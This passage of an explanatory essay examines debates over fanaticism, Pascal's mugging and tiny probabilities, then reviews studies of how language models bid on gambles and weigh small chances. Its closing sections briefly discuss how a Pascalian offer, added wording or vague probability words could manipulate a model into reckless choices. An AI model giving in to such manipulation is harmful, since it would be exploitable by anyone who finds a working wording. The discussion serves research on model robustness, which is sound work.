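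A closer test would ask donors to choose between a sure dollar for a hunger charity and a 1% chance of $100 for the same charity. The money would be real, and none of it would go to the donor. Exley's students made choices of this kind when the Red Cross got the money in both cases, and they favoured the gamble when the chance was 5%. Researchers could test much longer odds without spending much, because a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100,000 donation costs a dollar on average. They could not test odds anywhere near as long as those in Long-Shot Utopia, because a gamble worth a dollar on average would then need a prize of a billion billion dollars, far more money than exists.

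## Whether the psychology discredits the refusal

Most of the British donors preferred malaria nets and similar causes to a gamble on preventing nuclear war, and most people would probably choose the charity in Long-Shot Utopia too. This doesn't show that they would be right. Wilkinson argues that people handle small probabilities so badly that their distaste for fanaticism is poor evidence against it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an attempt to discredit a judgment by tracing it to an unreliable process.

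### Wilkinson's argument step by step

Wilkinson shares the intuition that the argument is meant to discredit. In an example called Dyson's Wager, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The alternative is research on positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day run the minds of infinitely many people living blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the bed nets would save a billion people. "Surely not, says my own intuition," Wilkinson writes. The case for distrusting that intuition runs as follows:

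1. Many people reject fanaticism mainly because it seems absurd.
2. In several experiments, people treated chances as high as 1% as if they were zero.
3. On reflection, treating 1% as zero is clearly foolish.
4. Intuitions about improbable events are therefore unreliable, and the recoil from fanatical verdicts is one of those intuitions.
5. So the recoil deserves little weight.

The claim that people treat 1% as zero is only partly true. When students bid for insurance against a 1% risk, some bid nothing, but the others typically bid several times the expected loss. The jurors who seemed to ignore the rate of false fingerprint matches may have reasoned correctly, and a careful patient might rate a 1% chance of harm as zero on a coarse scale. Wilkinson also lists famous fallacies such as the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails because a coin has just landed heads) and the neglect of base rates.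 These are errors in judging how likely something is, but the donor in Long-Shot Utopia is told the odds and doesn't have to estimate them.

Few people would defend treating a 1% chance as zero, and even Buffon's rule doesn't do so. Someone who did would choose to save 1,000 people for certain over a 1% chance of saving a million, even though the gamble would save 9,000 more people in expectation.

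### From 1% to one in a billion billion

A donor who rounds every chance below 2% to zero will refuse to fund the research in Long-Shot Utopia, which has only a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success. The donor would refuse whether fanaticism was true or false, so the refusal is no evidence either way. The debunking argument works well here, but it only removes a reason to reject fanaticism and doesn't provide a reason to accept it. Wilkinson offers other arguments for fanaticism that don't rely on the psychology.

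It is much less clear that rounding explains most people's refusal. The students who overpaid to insure against a 1% risk hadn't rounded it to zero, and the finance students at Wharton kept insurance prices near the expected loss. If these people would also turn down the research in Long-Shot Utopia, their refusal needs another explanation. Nobody appears to have asked the same people about both kinds of odds. Wilkinson's diagnosis would look much stronger if good judges of a 1% risk accepted the research, and much weaker if they refused as often as everyone else.

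A person can also think that a 1% chance matters and a 10⁻¹⁸ chance doesn't. This view may be wrong, but experiments on 1% risks can't show that, because the person agrees with Wilkinson about those risks.

### Biases that favour accepting

Some biases push people towards accepting long shots, and a debunking argument is even-handed only if it includes them too. For example, people overweight small chances in gambles for money. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, they give a 10⁻¹⁸ chance about ten million times the weight it should have. If donors overweighted the research's chance by that much and still chose the charity, correcting their error would make them more confident in refusing.

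The formula is based on chances of at least 1 in 100, so it may not describe how anyone responds to a chance of 10⁻¹⁸. But Wilkinson extrapolates just as far from the same starting point, in the opposite direction.

Critics of fanaticism can use probability neglect to make a debunking argument of their own. Someone drawn to a Pascalian offer may be responding to the thought of the prize and hardly at all to the odds. Wilkinson could fairly reply that the philosophical case for fanaticism consists of formal arguments, which don't depend on how tempting anyone finds such offers.

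Defenders of fanaticism would do better to appeal to scope insensitivity, which can make a donor refuse even when they weigh the odds perfectly. If every happy life counts equally, it is plainly a mistake to react to 10²⁷ lives as if they were a million. But scope insensitivity can't explain every refusal, since Barrett counts every life equally and still rejects the research.

### Reflection, and intuitions on both sides

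Barrett grants that first impressions of tiny probabilities may mislead people, but argues that the conviction that fanaticism is wrong grows stronger the more one thinks about it. One reason is a version of the St. Petersburg game that creates happy lives instead of paying money. Given some widely accepted assumptions, fanaticism implies that some gambles like this one are better than every outcome they could produce, which Barrett finds close to paradoxical.

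Another reason is that, under the same assumptions, fanaticism implies that any chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than a guarantee of any finite good. Fanatics would then have to spend their lives looking for actions that make an infinitely good outcome very slightly more likely.

These arguments are a good answer to Wilkinson, because a habit of rounding 1% to zero doesn't explain why anyone finds them convincing. But they don't show that reflection generally leads people away from fanaticism. Wilkinson has thought about the same problems and concluded in favour of it, and Barrett has no data on how people's opinions change as they think. Philosophers may also look for arguments to support a reaction they had from the start.

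*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why intuition matters so much here. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by a thousandth, so each looks well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night. A theory that recommends ending up with such a ticket is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. A theory that rejects one of the swaps is timid, because it passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better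 than C, then A must be better than C. Every theory has to accept one of these options, and all three seem wrong. People therefore tend to choose by asking which they find hardest to believe, so discrediting one of those reactions could change the answer.

The psychology also casts doubt on the appeal of the swaps. People may approve of a swap because they overlook a loss of one part in a thousand, and nobody has an intuitive sense of the difference between 10⁴⁹'⁹⁹⁹ years and ten times as many. If intuitions about small probabilities and huge numbers deserve little weight, then both a leading argument for fanaticism and the leading argument against it are weaker.

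Wilkinson concedes that some people will consider rejecting a swap only a minor drawback. Wilkinson thinks the stronger arguments are about consistency, for example about whether the ranking of two options today should depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examined two such arguments and found neither persuasive, because the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. Narrower versions of these principles do support fanaticism, however, and Russell doesn't claim to know whether it is true.

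### Assuming the answer

A debunking argument can also fail by assuming what it needs to prove. Yeo imagines someone who believes that caution is the correct attitude to risk, notices that many people allow gambles with lives, and concludes that their judgments are unreliable. Anyone undecided about caution would have no reason to agree. For the same reason, critics of fanaticism need not accept that they are confused just because they reject what expected value theory recommends.

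Wilkinson avoids this problem at 1% by starting from an error that both sides recognise. The problem returns in the step from 1% to 10⁻¹⁸, which will persuade only people who already think the two chances should be treated the same way.

Yeo proposes a weaker assumption, that a person's attitude to risk should be the same at every probability. Several common reasons for caution, and for going by the expected number of lives, apply equally at 10% and 90%. If people's attitudes changed between those odds, at least one of their judgments would be mistaken. (Yeo found no such change, though the samples were too small to rule out a moderate one.)

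Even this assumption becomes controversial at extreme odds. The argument from solidarity, for example, may require only a significant chance of rescuing everyone, and Yeo suggests that 90% might count as significant while 10% might not. Someone who holds this view can treat 10⁻¹⁸ differently from 90% without being inconsistent.

Requiring consistency also doesn't settle which judgment to give up. Yeo suggests keeping whichever one people are more confident about. This advice favours fanaticism if people are surer that they should take a 1% chance of saving a million lives than that they should refuse Long-Shot Utopia, but Barrett is apparently sure of both.

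### When refusing has the higher expected value

Refusing a mugger may be correct even by ordinary expected value reasoning. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue Bostrom's dialogue. After Pascal's other defences fail, a stranger points out that he has considered only what might happen if he pays. If he keeps his wallet, one of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. Both this reward and the mugger's are absurdly unlikely, and Pascal has no reason to think either is likelier than the other, so they cancel out. The only remaining difference is that he loses his wallet if he pays. Hiller and Hasan call this the many-muggers response, after the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager.

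Let V be the reward, c the value of the wallet, p the chance of receiving V after paying, and q the chance of receiving it after refusing. Paying is better only if

(p − q) × V > c

In Bostrom's story, p is 10⁻¹⁶, V is 10¹⁸ happy days and the wallet is worth one happy day. Pascal should therefore keep the wallet as long as q is at least 99% of p.

But the larger the promise, the more closely the two chances have to match. If the mugger offers a million times as many days, q must be within a hundred-millionth of p, and any larger advantage for the mugger makes paying worthwhile again. Barrett, writing about infinite rewards, thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if remote possibilities cancelled exactly in every case. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no grounds for expecting more from one set of remote possibilities than from the other, though they allow that if he did, perhaps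 he should pay.

They also argue that making the offer counts against the mugger. A being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need 10 livres, while an ordinary swindler would. If such beings are a tenth as likely as ordinary people to ask a stranger for his wallet, then by Bayes' rule the request cuts the chance that this man has magic powers to about a tenth of what it was. If that lowers p to 10⁻¹⁷ and leaves q at 10⁻¹⁶, paying is worth 10 happy days in expectation and refusing is worth 100, and a bigger promise widens the gap.

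Few of the people who laugh at a mugger have worked any of this out. They may just distrust strangers who make extravagant promises, but that habit can be reliable even if they can't explain why. According to Hiller and Hasan, the people who pay are the ones making a mistake, because the mugger has drawn their attention to one remote possibility and away from all the others. Hiller and Hasan mention loss aversion as a possible psychological cause of refusing. On Bostrom's figures, it wouldn't be enough to produce a refusal, since counting the loss of the wallet double would make it equivalent to losing only two happy days, against an expected gain of 100.

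The many-muggers response doesn't apply to Long-Shot Utopia. Barrett stipulates the odds and rules out any other effects, so the donor can't hope for an equally unlikely reward from choosing the charity. Hiller and Hasan also don't recommend ignoring small chances in general. They think a driver should count the slight risk that one car's emissions will make the world worse, because driving is more likely to do harm than good.

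Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, suspects that people refuse muggers because their stories are outlandish, not because the odds are low. In one case, a shifty man asks for pocket change to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In another, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children offers, for the same pocket change, to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would walk away from the man but pay the warlord, even if the two offers had the same expected value. A working spell, unlike snow in Los Angeles, would overturn our understanding of how the world works, and Kaczmarek proposes that rational people may ignore possibilities that would do so.

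If Kaczmarek is right about why people refuse, we can learn little about their response to muggers from experiments with poker chips, because drawing a red chip isn't outlandish. But the evidence is one philosopher's reaction and some conversations, in which a few people thought it was fine to turn down both offers. Readers will also find snow in Los Angeles far more likely than interdimensional magic, whatever Kaczmarek stipulates, so a rule of ignoring extremely low probabilities could produce the same pair of answers.

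### A fanatic's case for hesitating

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a form of fanaticism but also argues that people are often right to hesitate. The argument starts with a volcano that threatens two islands. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island, where there is one person, but has a one-in-three chance of reaching the large island, where there are four.

Suppose nobody knows who is on which island. Each of the five has a 1/5 chance of being the person on the small island, so heading there gives everyone a 3/15 chance of survival. Heading for the large island gives everyone a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance, so the gamble is better for each of them. Learning who is where shouldn't change which rescue is better, since it doesn't matter who survives, so the boat should head for the large island in the original case too.

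The reasoning works for any numbers. If 1,000 people are on the small island, 10²⁷ are on the large one and the chance of reaching them is 10⁻¹⁸, then playing safe gives each person about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of survival and gambling gives each about 10⁻¹⁸. Kowalczyk thinks that even someone who usually ignores tiny probabilities should prefer the larger chance of staying alive. (The argument covers only rescues, so it doesn't directly apply to Long-Shot Utopia, where the research would create new lives.)

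Wilkinson attributes people's unease to confusion about small probabilities, but Kowalczyk offers a kinder explanation. Imagine that a reliable expert puts the chance that a small donation will save 100 quadrillion lives at 1 in 80 quadrillion. The donation would save 1.25 lives in expectation, slightly more than saving one person for certain. But even good estimates have a margin of error, and if this one could be off by up to just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved ranges from 0.25 to 2.25. A sensible donor should be quite unsure that the gamble is better, even if fanaticism is true.

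Doubt about the estimate explains hesitation better than refusal. If the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the average is still 1.25 lives, and someone who goes by expected value should take the gamble, though without much confidence in it. In Long-Shot Utopia, a margin of error of 1 in 100 quadrillion would be ten times the stated chance, so the true chance could be anywhere from zero to eleven times the stated one. A probability can't be less than zero, so a margin that wide leaves more room above the estimate than below it.

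### Permission to ignore small chances

Probability discounting would directly justify refusing Long-Shot Utopia, because it allows rational agents to ignore chances below some threshold. The philosopher Nick Smith, whose argument Wilkinson sets out, starts from the agreed point that people may ignore outcomes with zero probability. He argues that because nobody can measure probabilities with perfect precision, a usable rule has to tolerate some small error, ε, so people may also ignore outcomes with probabilities below ε.

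Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a tolerance of its own. People could then ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith's preferred version also protects less than it seems to, because when a choice has finitely many outcomes, it sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome. A donor in Long-Shot Utopia would therefore still have to count the research's chance of success.

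Bradley Monton argues that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to make the huge number of attempts needed for long shots to pay off reliably. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, where many people's gambles can average out. At odds of 10⁻¹⁸, averaging out would take vastly more decision-makers than there are people alive, but Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many.

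These rules only partly match people's behaviour. Monton's threshold of 1 in two quadrillion is 20 trillion times lower than the 1% risk that some students ignored, so Monton can agree with Wilkinson that those students made a mistake.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude unlikely events from their decisions become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. People do sometimes respond that way. For example, they offered the same average premium for very different accident risks at a chemical plant. But someone who ignored those risks would have offered nothing. Lottery players also pay for very remote chances.

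Everyday precautions suggest that many people take one-in-a-million risks seriously. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in which cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and wearing a helmet or a seat belt doesn't seem fanatical. These precautions are weak evidence of a cut-off, because laws and habit encourage them and the risks add up over many trips. If people do use cut-offs, these must vary enormously between people and situations.

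A simple cut-off is also hard to apply, because every outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. Ten more years of life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), whose title names the view after Nicolaus Bernoulli, notes that some lotteries consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that nobody should ignore.

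Beckstead and Thomas describe, but don't endorse, a repair they call tail discounting. It uses the very best and very worst results of a gamble, up to a small total probability at each end, only to break ties. With a threshold of one in a million, a donor can ignore the chance that the research in Long-Shot Utopia succeeds, and so chooses the charity.

Barrett shows that a background chance of success can reverse this verdict. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever the donor does, and funding the research raises it to 1.0000000000000001%. An outcome with a 1% chance isn't in the tail, so tail discounting counts the whole increase, which is worth a billion lives, and recommends the research. Yet the donation is still just as unlikely to make a difference. Barrett is therefore drawn to a different rule, which ignores tiny chances of making a difference. Under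 this rule, the background chance doesn't matter, and the donor should again choose the charity.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nearly all real long shots have a background chance of this kind. A candidate may win without one particular citizen's vote, and humanity may survive without one particular donor's gift. Tarsney objects to Barrett's rule because Tarsney thinks people should care about how things turn out, not about how much difference they make themselves. Tarsney also proves that no one can reject fanaticism in all such cases without giving up at least one of three very plausible principles, one of which forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Tarsney favours a view that lets people have no settled preference in some of these cases, rather than concluding that everyone must be a fanatic.

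Barrett's rule seems closer to how people think, since prospect theory assumes they judge gains from their current position. If they thought about the total chance of 10²⁷ lives instead, the background chance would greatly reduce the usual overweighting. The 1992 formula gives an increase of 10⁻¹⁸ about ten million times its proper weight when the chance starts at zero, but only about three times when it starts at 1%. Researchers could test this by describing Long-Shot Utopia to two groups and mentioning the 1% background chance to only one. People who follow tail discounting should choose the charity unless they hear about the background chance, while those who follow Barrett's rule should choose it either way.

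## Whether language models pick up these human habits

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. People wrote most of that text, so a model might learn how people respond to small chances. It might then refuse Long-Shot Utopia for the same reasons a person would, but a model can also give a humanlike answer for reasons no person has.

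### How a habit could pass from people to a model

Some training text records human choices, such as online posts explaining why people buy lottery tickets or go without flood insurance, and psychology papers reporting what participants bid. A model can learn the typical answer from such text without learning whatever led people to give it. The St. Petersburg game is an especially awkward case because it is so famous that most models have probably been trained on both the proof that its expected value is infinite and the remark that few people would pay even $25 to play.

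Other text teaches expected value, and developers also train "reasoning models" to work through mathematical problems step by step before they answer. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent who always maximises expected payoff, while the correlation for the conversational models was below 0.5. The conversational models weren't much like people either, since the best match with the human answers was only 0.42.

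Ge and colleagues also compared differently trained versions of freely downloadable models. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics followed expected payoff far more closely than the version trained for conversation, and two other model families showed the same pattern. Training in mathematics therefore seems to weaken whatever human habits a model has. However, the choices came from only three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers picked because people depart from expected value on them.

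A third influence is the tuning that follows initial training. Developers tune the resulting "base model" to follow instructions, using sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, or a written set of principles. If the raters like cautious financial advice, the tuned model may sound cautious whatever the initial training text contained.

A model can also come to resemble people without any of this. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a tiny model only on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, so it had never read about a human choice. They chose the probabilities to match how often English phrases express them, and the amounts to match withdrawals from British bank accounts. When they fitted a probability-weighting function to the model's internal representations of probabilities, the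 best-fitting exponent was 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people.

That result has two limits. The researchers fitted a statistical formula to human choices, using the tiny model's internal numbers to predict them, rather than having the model choose between gambles itself. The equations also rounded probabilities to two decimal places, so the smallest probability above zero was 1 in 100. Still, a human-shaped weighting curve in a language model is poor evidence that the model copied the curve from people.

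### What 28 models bid for the coin game

The most direct test uses the St. Petersburg game. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play, with prizes starting at $2. They asked each model 10 times at a temperature of 0 and 30 times at 0.7 (a higher temperature makes replies more random), and took its median answer at each setting. At 0.7, 26 models gave finite bids, and the median across models was $10. At 0, 25 did, and the median was $20.

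These bids are small, like people's bids, but still higher. The median bids that Hayden and Platt collected come to between $3 and $3.50 when scaled up to prizes of this size.

The wording of the question may have influenced the bids. It required a specific number of dollars and gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples, which discourages an answer of "infinity" and suggests the amounts that turned out to be the medians. But another version had no examples and made the models calculate the expected value first. Of the 28 models, 23 still gave finite bids, and the medians were again $10 and $20. Most of the models could evidently work out that the game has infinite expected value and still bid only a small amount.

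Huang and colleagues next changed the game to see whether the caution would last. In one version the flipping stops after 20 tosses, and a player who never gets heads receives 2²⁰ dollars. Its expected value is exactly $21, made up of $1 for each toss and $1 for the run of 20 tails. The table shows how many models went to the mathematical limit in this and three other versions. (An infinite bid also counts as going to the limit.)

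| Change to the game | Mathematical limit | Models at the limit, temperature 0 | Models at the limit, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 20 tosses | $21 | 25 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Player has $10,000 and plays 100 times | $100 a game | 15 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Player has either $100 or $10,000 | All the player's money | 13 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Player has a low-, middle- or high-paid job | An infinite bid | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

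The capped game never pays more than the original, and it pays less after a long run of tails. Yet the counts imply that at least 12 models bid $10 or less for the original game and more than twice as much for the capped one. Neither risk aversion nor ignoring remote prizes can explain bidding more for a worse game. A likelier explanation is that the cap turned the question into an arithmetic problem with a neat answer, which most of the models gave.

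A model that bids $21 also cannot be rounding tiny chances to zero, because it is counting every outcome at full value. Eight of those dollars come from outcomes with chances below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, including two from outcomes with a chance of about one in a million.

The versions that mention the player's money are more worrying. Someone who pays $10,000 for one game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting it back. At the higher temperature only two models had made infinite bids for the original game, so at least 11 of those that went to the limit here had previously named a finite price. Telling them how much they had to spend was enough to make them stake it. Offering $100 a game for 100 games is nearly as rash. By Feller's rule the fair price is then about $6.60 a game, and a player who pays $100 will very probably lose most of the $10,000. Both bids make sense to someone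 who goes by expected payoff alone, and that person would also accept many Pascalian offers. (No model had any real money to lose.)

The job titles had a weaker effect. Most models bid the same amount for all three jobs or made bids that didn't rise with pay. Huang and colleagues count that as a failure to respond as people do, but they didn't ask people the same questions. Their standard for the capped game is also doubtful, because a model had to lower its bid to count as human-like. When Hayden and Platt varied the maximum number of flips, the median human bid hardly changed. A model that bid $10 with or without the cap would have behaved much like those people and failed the test. A better standard would barely change the result for the capped game, because very few models avoided the limit there, but it could change the other results.

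### What tuning changes

If caution comes from later training, a tuned model should be more cautious than its base version. Huang and colleagues compared the two at a temperature of 0. Tuning lowered 25 of 48 bids, left 18 unchanged and raised five. They also labelled how each model responded to changes in the game, and 30 of those 42 labels stayed the same after tuning. Tuning seems to lower bids more readily than it makes models respond to the game as people do.

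The 48 and 42 comparisons all come from three pairs of models in one family, Alibaba's Qwen, so the evidence is narrower than those counts suggest. Three pairs, two wordings of the question and eight versions of the game make 48 comparisons, and leaving out the original game makes 42. Some labels also seem to count more than once, because one label covers both amounts of wealth and another covers all three jobs. One of the three supposed base models doesn't have "Base" in its name, as the other two do, so its developers may already have tuned it.

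After tuning, the number of human-like labels rose from two to five at the lower temperature but fell from three to one at the higher temperature. With so few pairs, neither change means much.

Asking the models to imagine being human was about as ineffective. At a temperature of 0, it raised the number of human-like labels from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 labels that were not human-like did not change. If the models understood well how people play the game and only needed a reminder, the instruction should have had a larger effect.

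The choice of models limits how far the study's results apply to models in general. Huang and colleagues excluded models that couldn't calculate the game's expected value, including nine more pairs of base and tuned versions. The remaining models are the ones most likely to bid $21. But the researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in nearly all of them, and Ge and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning would bring bids closer to expected value. The newest models in the study date from April 2026, and developers have since replaced them.

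### Stories, symbols and even odds

The wording of a choice can change how much risk a language model takes, even when the odds and payoffs stay the same. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models seven stories about business, careers, sport and international conflict. Each story offered a choice between half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two. Some versions described the points as gains and others as losses avoided. Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble more to avoid losses than to make gains, and the models clearly did so in four of the seven stories but did the opposite in the career story.

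The largest effect came from a scenario about a championship match. When the team was level with two minutes left, the models chose the safe tactic 89% of the time. When it was 15 points behind, they chose the longest shot 86% of the time. Gambling is sensible for a coach who is 15 points down, because conceding half a point less gains nothing, so at least part of the apparent bias reflects an understanding of sport.

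Payne then gave two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, the same choices in mathematical symbols, and the effect disappeared. The models rated the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers, and when Payne made them pick one, they always took the sure half-point. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the stories. That may be right, but o3's worked solutions assume that value rises linearly with points. If the problem stated that assumption, the models had to go by expected value, and "equally good" was the only correct answer.

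Choosing the sure half-point over a gamble of equal expected value is weak evidence about Long-Shot Utopia, where the research has a million times the charity's expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, for stakes of up to £12. The models also preferred the sure amount when the expected values were equal, but a better gamble easily overcame that preference. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Most of the nine gave losses little of the extra weight that people give them.

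The same models looked much more human when Marks and Vollberg asked how good or bad each result would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. Rated one at a time, the amounts hardly mattered. The ratings grew as the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, so a prize 60 times as large scored at most about 4.5 times as high. That is scope insensitivity, and a similar exponent, 0.32, described people's sense of death tolls in wars. A base model showed it as well, so the flattening doesn't depend on tuning and may come from the original text. (A scale that stops at 50 probably exaggerates it.)

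When two of the models rated all the amounts in one list, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the flattening nearly disappeared. A choice already shows the amounts side by side, which may be why the models' reported feelings didn't reliably predict what they chose. If so, scope insensitivity may do little to make a model refuse Long-Shot Utopia.

Models that can calculate expected value don't always act on it. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes a betting game with a 30% chance of tripling the stake, which loses 10 cents per dollar on average. The researchers added up to five pieces of text to the instructions, two of which stated the odds and the payout. When four models could choose how much to bet, they went bankrupt in 11.5% of games with none of the added text and in 59% with all of it. Stating the odds helped a little when the amount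 of added text was the same, but many models still went bankrupt. A Pascalian mugger might therefore be more likely to persuade such a model by adding more text to the offer.

### Weighting exponents and the word "unlikely"

Language models' probability-weighting exponents do not cluster around the human one, as they should if the models had absorbed the human way of weighing probabilities. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models a series of lotteries that economists had designed for people, and fitted prospect theory to the answers. The fit was acceptable for only five models. The table shows what those five would do in Long-Shot Utopia if the formulas held at odds of 10⁻¹⁸, which are far smaller than the odds in the lotteries.

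| Who chose | Value exponent | Weighting exponent | Favoured option in Long-Shot Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 0.670 | 0.685 | Research, by a factor of about 5,600 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.577 | Research, by about 270 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 0.867 | Charity, by about 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 0.814 | Charity, by about 590 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.447 | 2.888 | Charity, by about 10⁴¹ |
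| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 3.645 | Charity, by about 10⁵⁵ |

Four of the five models would refuse, but for two different reasons. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash overweight small chances, as people do, but refuse because huge gains add so little value. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen2.5-7B refuse because they drastically underweight small chances, with weighting exponents far above 1. Someone who saw only the refusals could not tell these models apart and might call all four cautious. The instructions forbade GPT-5 Mini and Gemini to calculate expected values, which they might otherwise have done.

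Pascalian offers often express probabilities in words instead of numbers, and models resemble people in how they interpret those words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people had in 20 earlier studies. But they tended to read "unlikely" and "improbable" as more probable than people do. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

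Petridis and colleagues attribute the shared order to the text that models learn from, because models of every size and from every developer show it. That is plausible, though they didn't compare base models with tuned ones. The scale is a bigger limitation for Pascalian offers. It allows only whole numbers, so a model can't give an answer between "never" and 1 in 100, and it has to report a chance of one in a billion billion as either 0 or something enormously larger.

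A mugger could exploit the gap between words and numbers by saying only that it is "possible" he has magic powers. A model that took the word to mean 51% would accept his offer. But Petridis and colleagues tested the words without any context, and no sensible model would interpret "possible" that way if it had the whole story. Wording still matters in ordinary lotteries. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers with matching words, the models' choices became less consistent and the fitted exponents shifted.

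### Training a model to act on its own probabilities

Developers can also teach expected value deliberately. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, worked with six small models. They first asked each model for the probability of some event, such as a student dropping out. Then they presented the same evidence with two costs attached, one for acting needlessly and one for failing to act. Acting is worthwhile if the probability is at least

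cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

Before any special training, models that answered without working through the problem first broke this rule in a quarter to a half of their decisions, even by the probabilities they had just stated. Their estimates also moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond ordinary random variation once they saw the stakes, although the evidence was the same. The published measure records only the size of this shift, not its direction. If a larger promise raises a model's estimate, the model is an easier target for a mugger, but if it lowers the estimate, the model has something like the healthy suspicion that protects people.

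Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that kept the original probability and applied the rule to it. This cut the shift to between 2 and 12 points. When the models also learned to write out the calculation, three of the larger ones broke the rule less than 2% of the time on familiar kinds of problem. They did worse when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as bets after training on insurance.

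By the rule that the models learned, Bostrom's Pascal should also hand over his wallet, since he should pay if the mugger's chance of delivering is above about 1 in 10¹⁸, and he puts it at 1 in 10¹⁶. The thresholds in the training examples ran only from 9% to 91%, and nobody has shown that the models would apply the rule at such extreme odds. If they do, a model that applies it perfectly will be more coherent than most people but also more likely to give in to a mugger like Pascal's.

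Another part of the training might help, in which the researchers removed one or both costs from some problems and taught the models to report what was missing instead of deciding. The best-trained versions recognised whether the information was complete at least 85% of the time, up from 11–43%. Hiller and Hasan's reply to the mugger also depends on noticing something missing, in their case what might happen if Pascal keeps his wallet. But noticing that a problem omits a stated kind of cost is much easier than thinking of a reward that nobody has mentioned.

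### What a model's refusal would reveal

Suppose a model turns down Long-Shot Utopia and gives the poor odds as its reason. This shows how the model responds to that wording, which is useful to anyone who plans to rely on it in similar cases, but it doesn't show that the model weighs small chances as people do. The model might be repeating a common opinion about Pascal's mugging, following a trained preference for cautious answers, or underweighting small chances far more than any person would.

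A model's explanation of its choice isn't much help either. In Payne's stories, o3 often calculated correctly that the options had equal expected value and was still swayed by the wording. People's explanations can be unreliable too, but we have independent evidence about their habits, such as loss aversion.

Changing the offer is a better test than asking about it, and models make this cheap. Researchers could give one model thousands of versions of the locked vaccine store, varying the number of coin flips and the number of lives, without the model remembering its earlier answers. They could compare base and tuned versions of the same model to see when a habit appears. The story would have to be new, because a model that recognises Pascal's mugging may recite the standard reply. (One of o3's answers to Payne mentioned prospect theory by name.)

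Whether human habits would be good for a model depends on which ones it picked up. Rounding tiny probabilities to zero, scope insensitivity and judging a gamble by its typical result would generally help it resist a Pascalian offer. Distrust of large promises would lead it to refuse Pascal's mugger but not a long-shot charity with well-supported odds.

Probability neglect and the overweighting of small chances would make a model easier to exploit. Refusing on principle to reward people who make extravagant demands may be more valuable to a model than to a person, because someone who finds a wording that works on one copy of a model can use it on every other copy.

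A protective habit such as treating a 1% chance as zero would keep a model safe from muggers but make it useless for advice about surgery or flood insurance. Expected value is a much better guide to those decisions. Of all the influences on models, it has the clearest evidence behind it, but it is also the one a mugger can most easily exploit.
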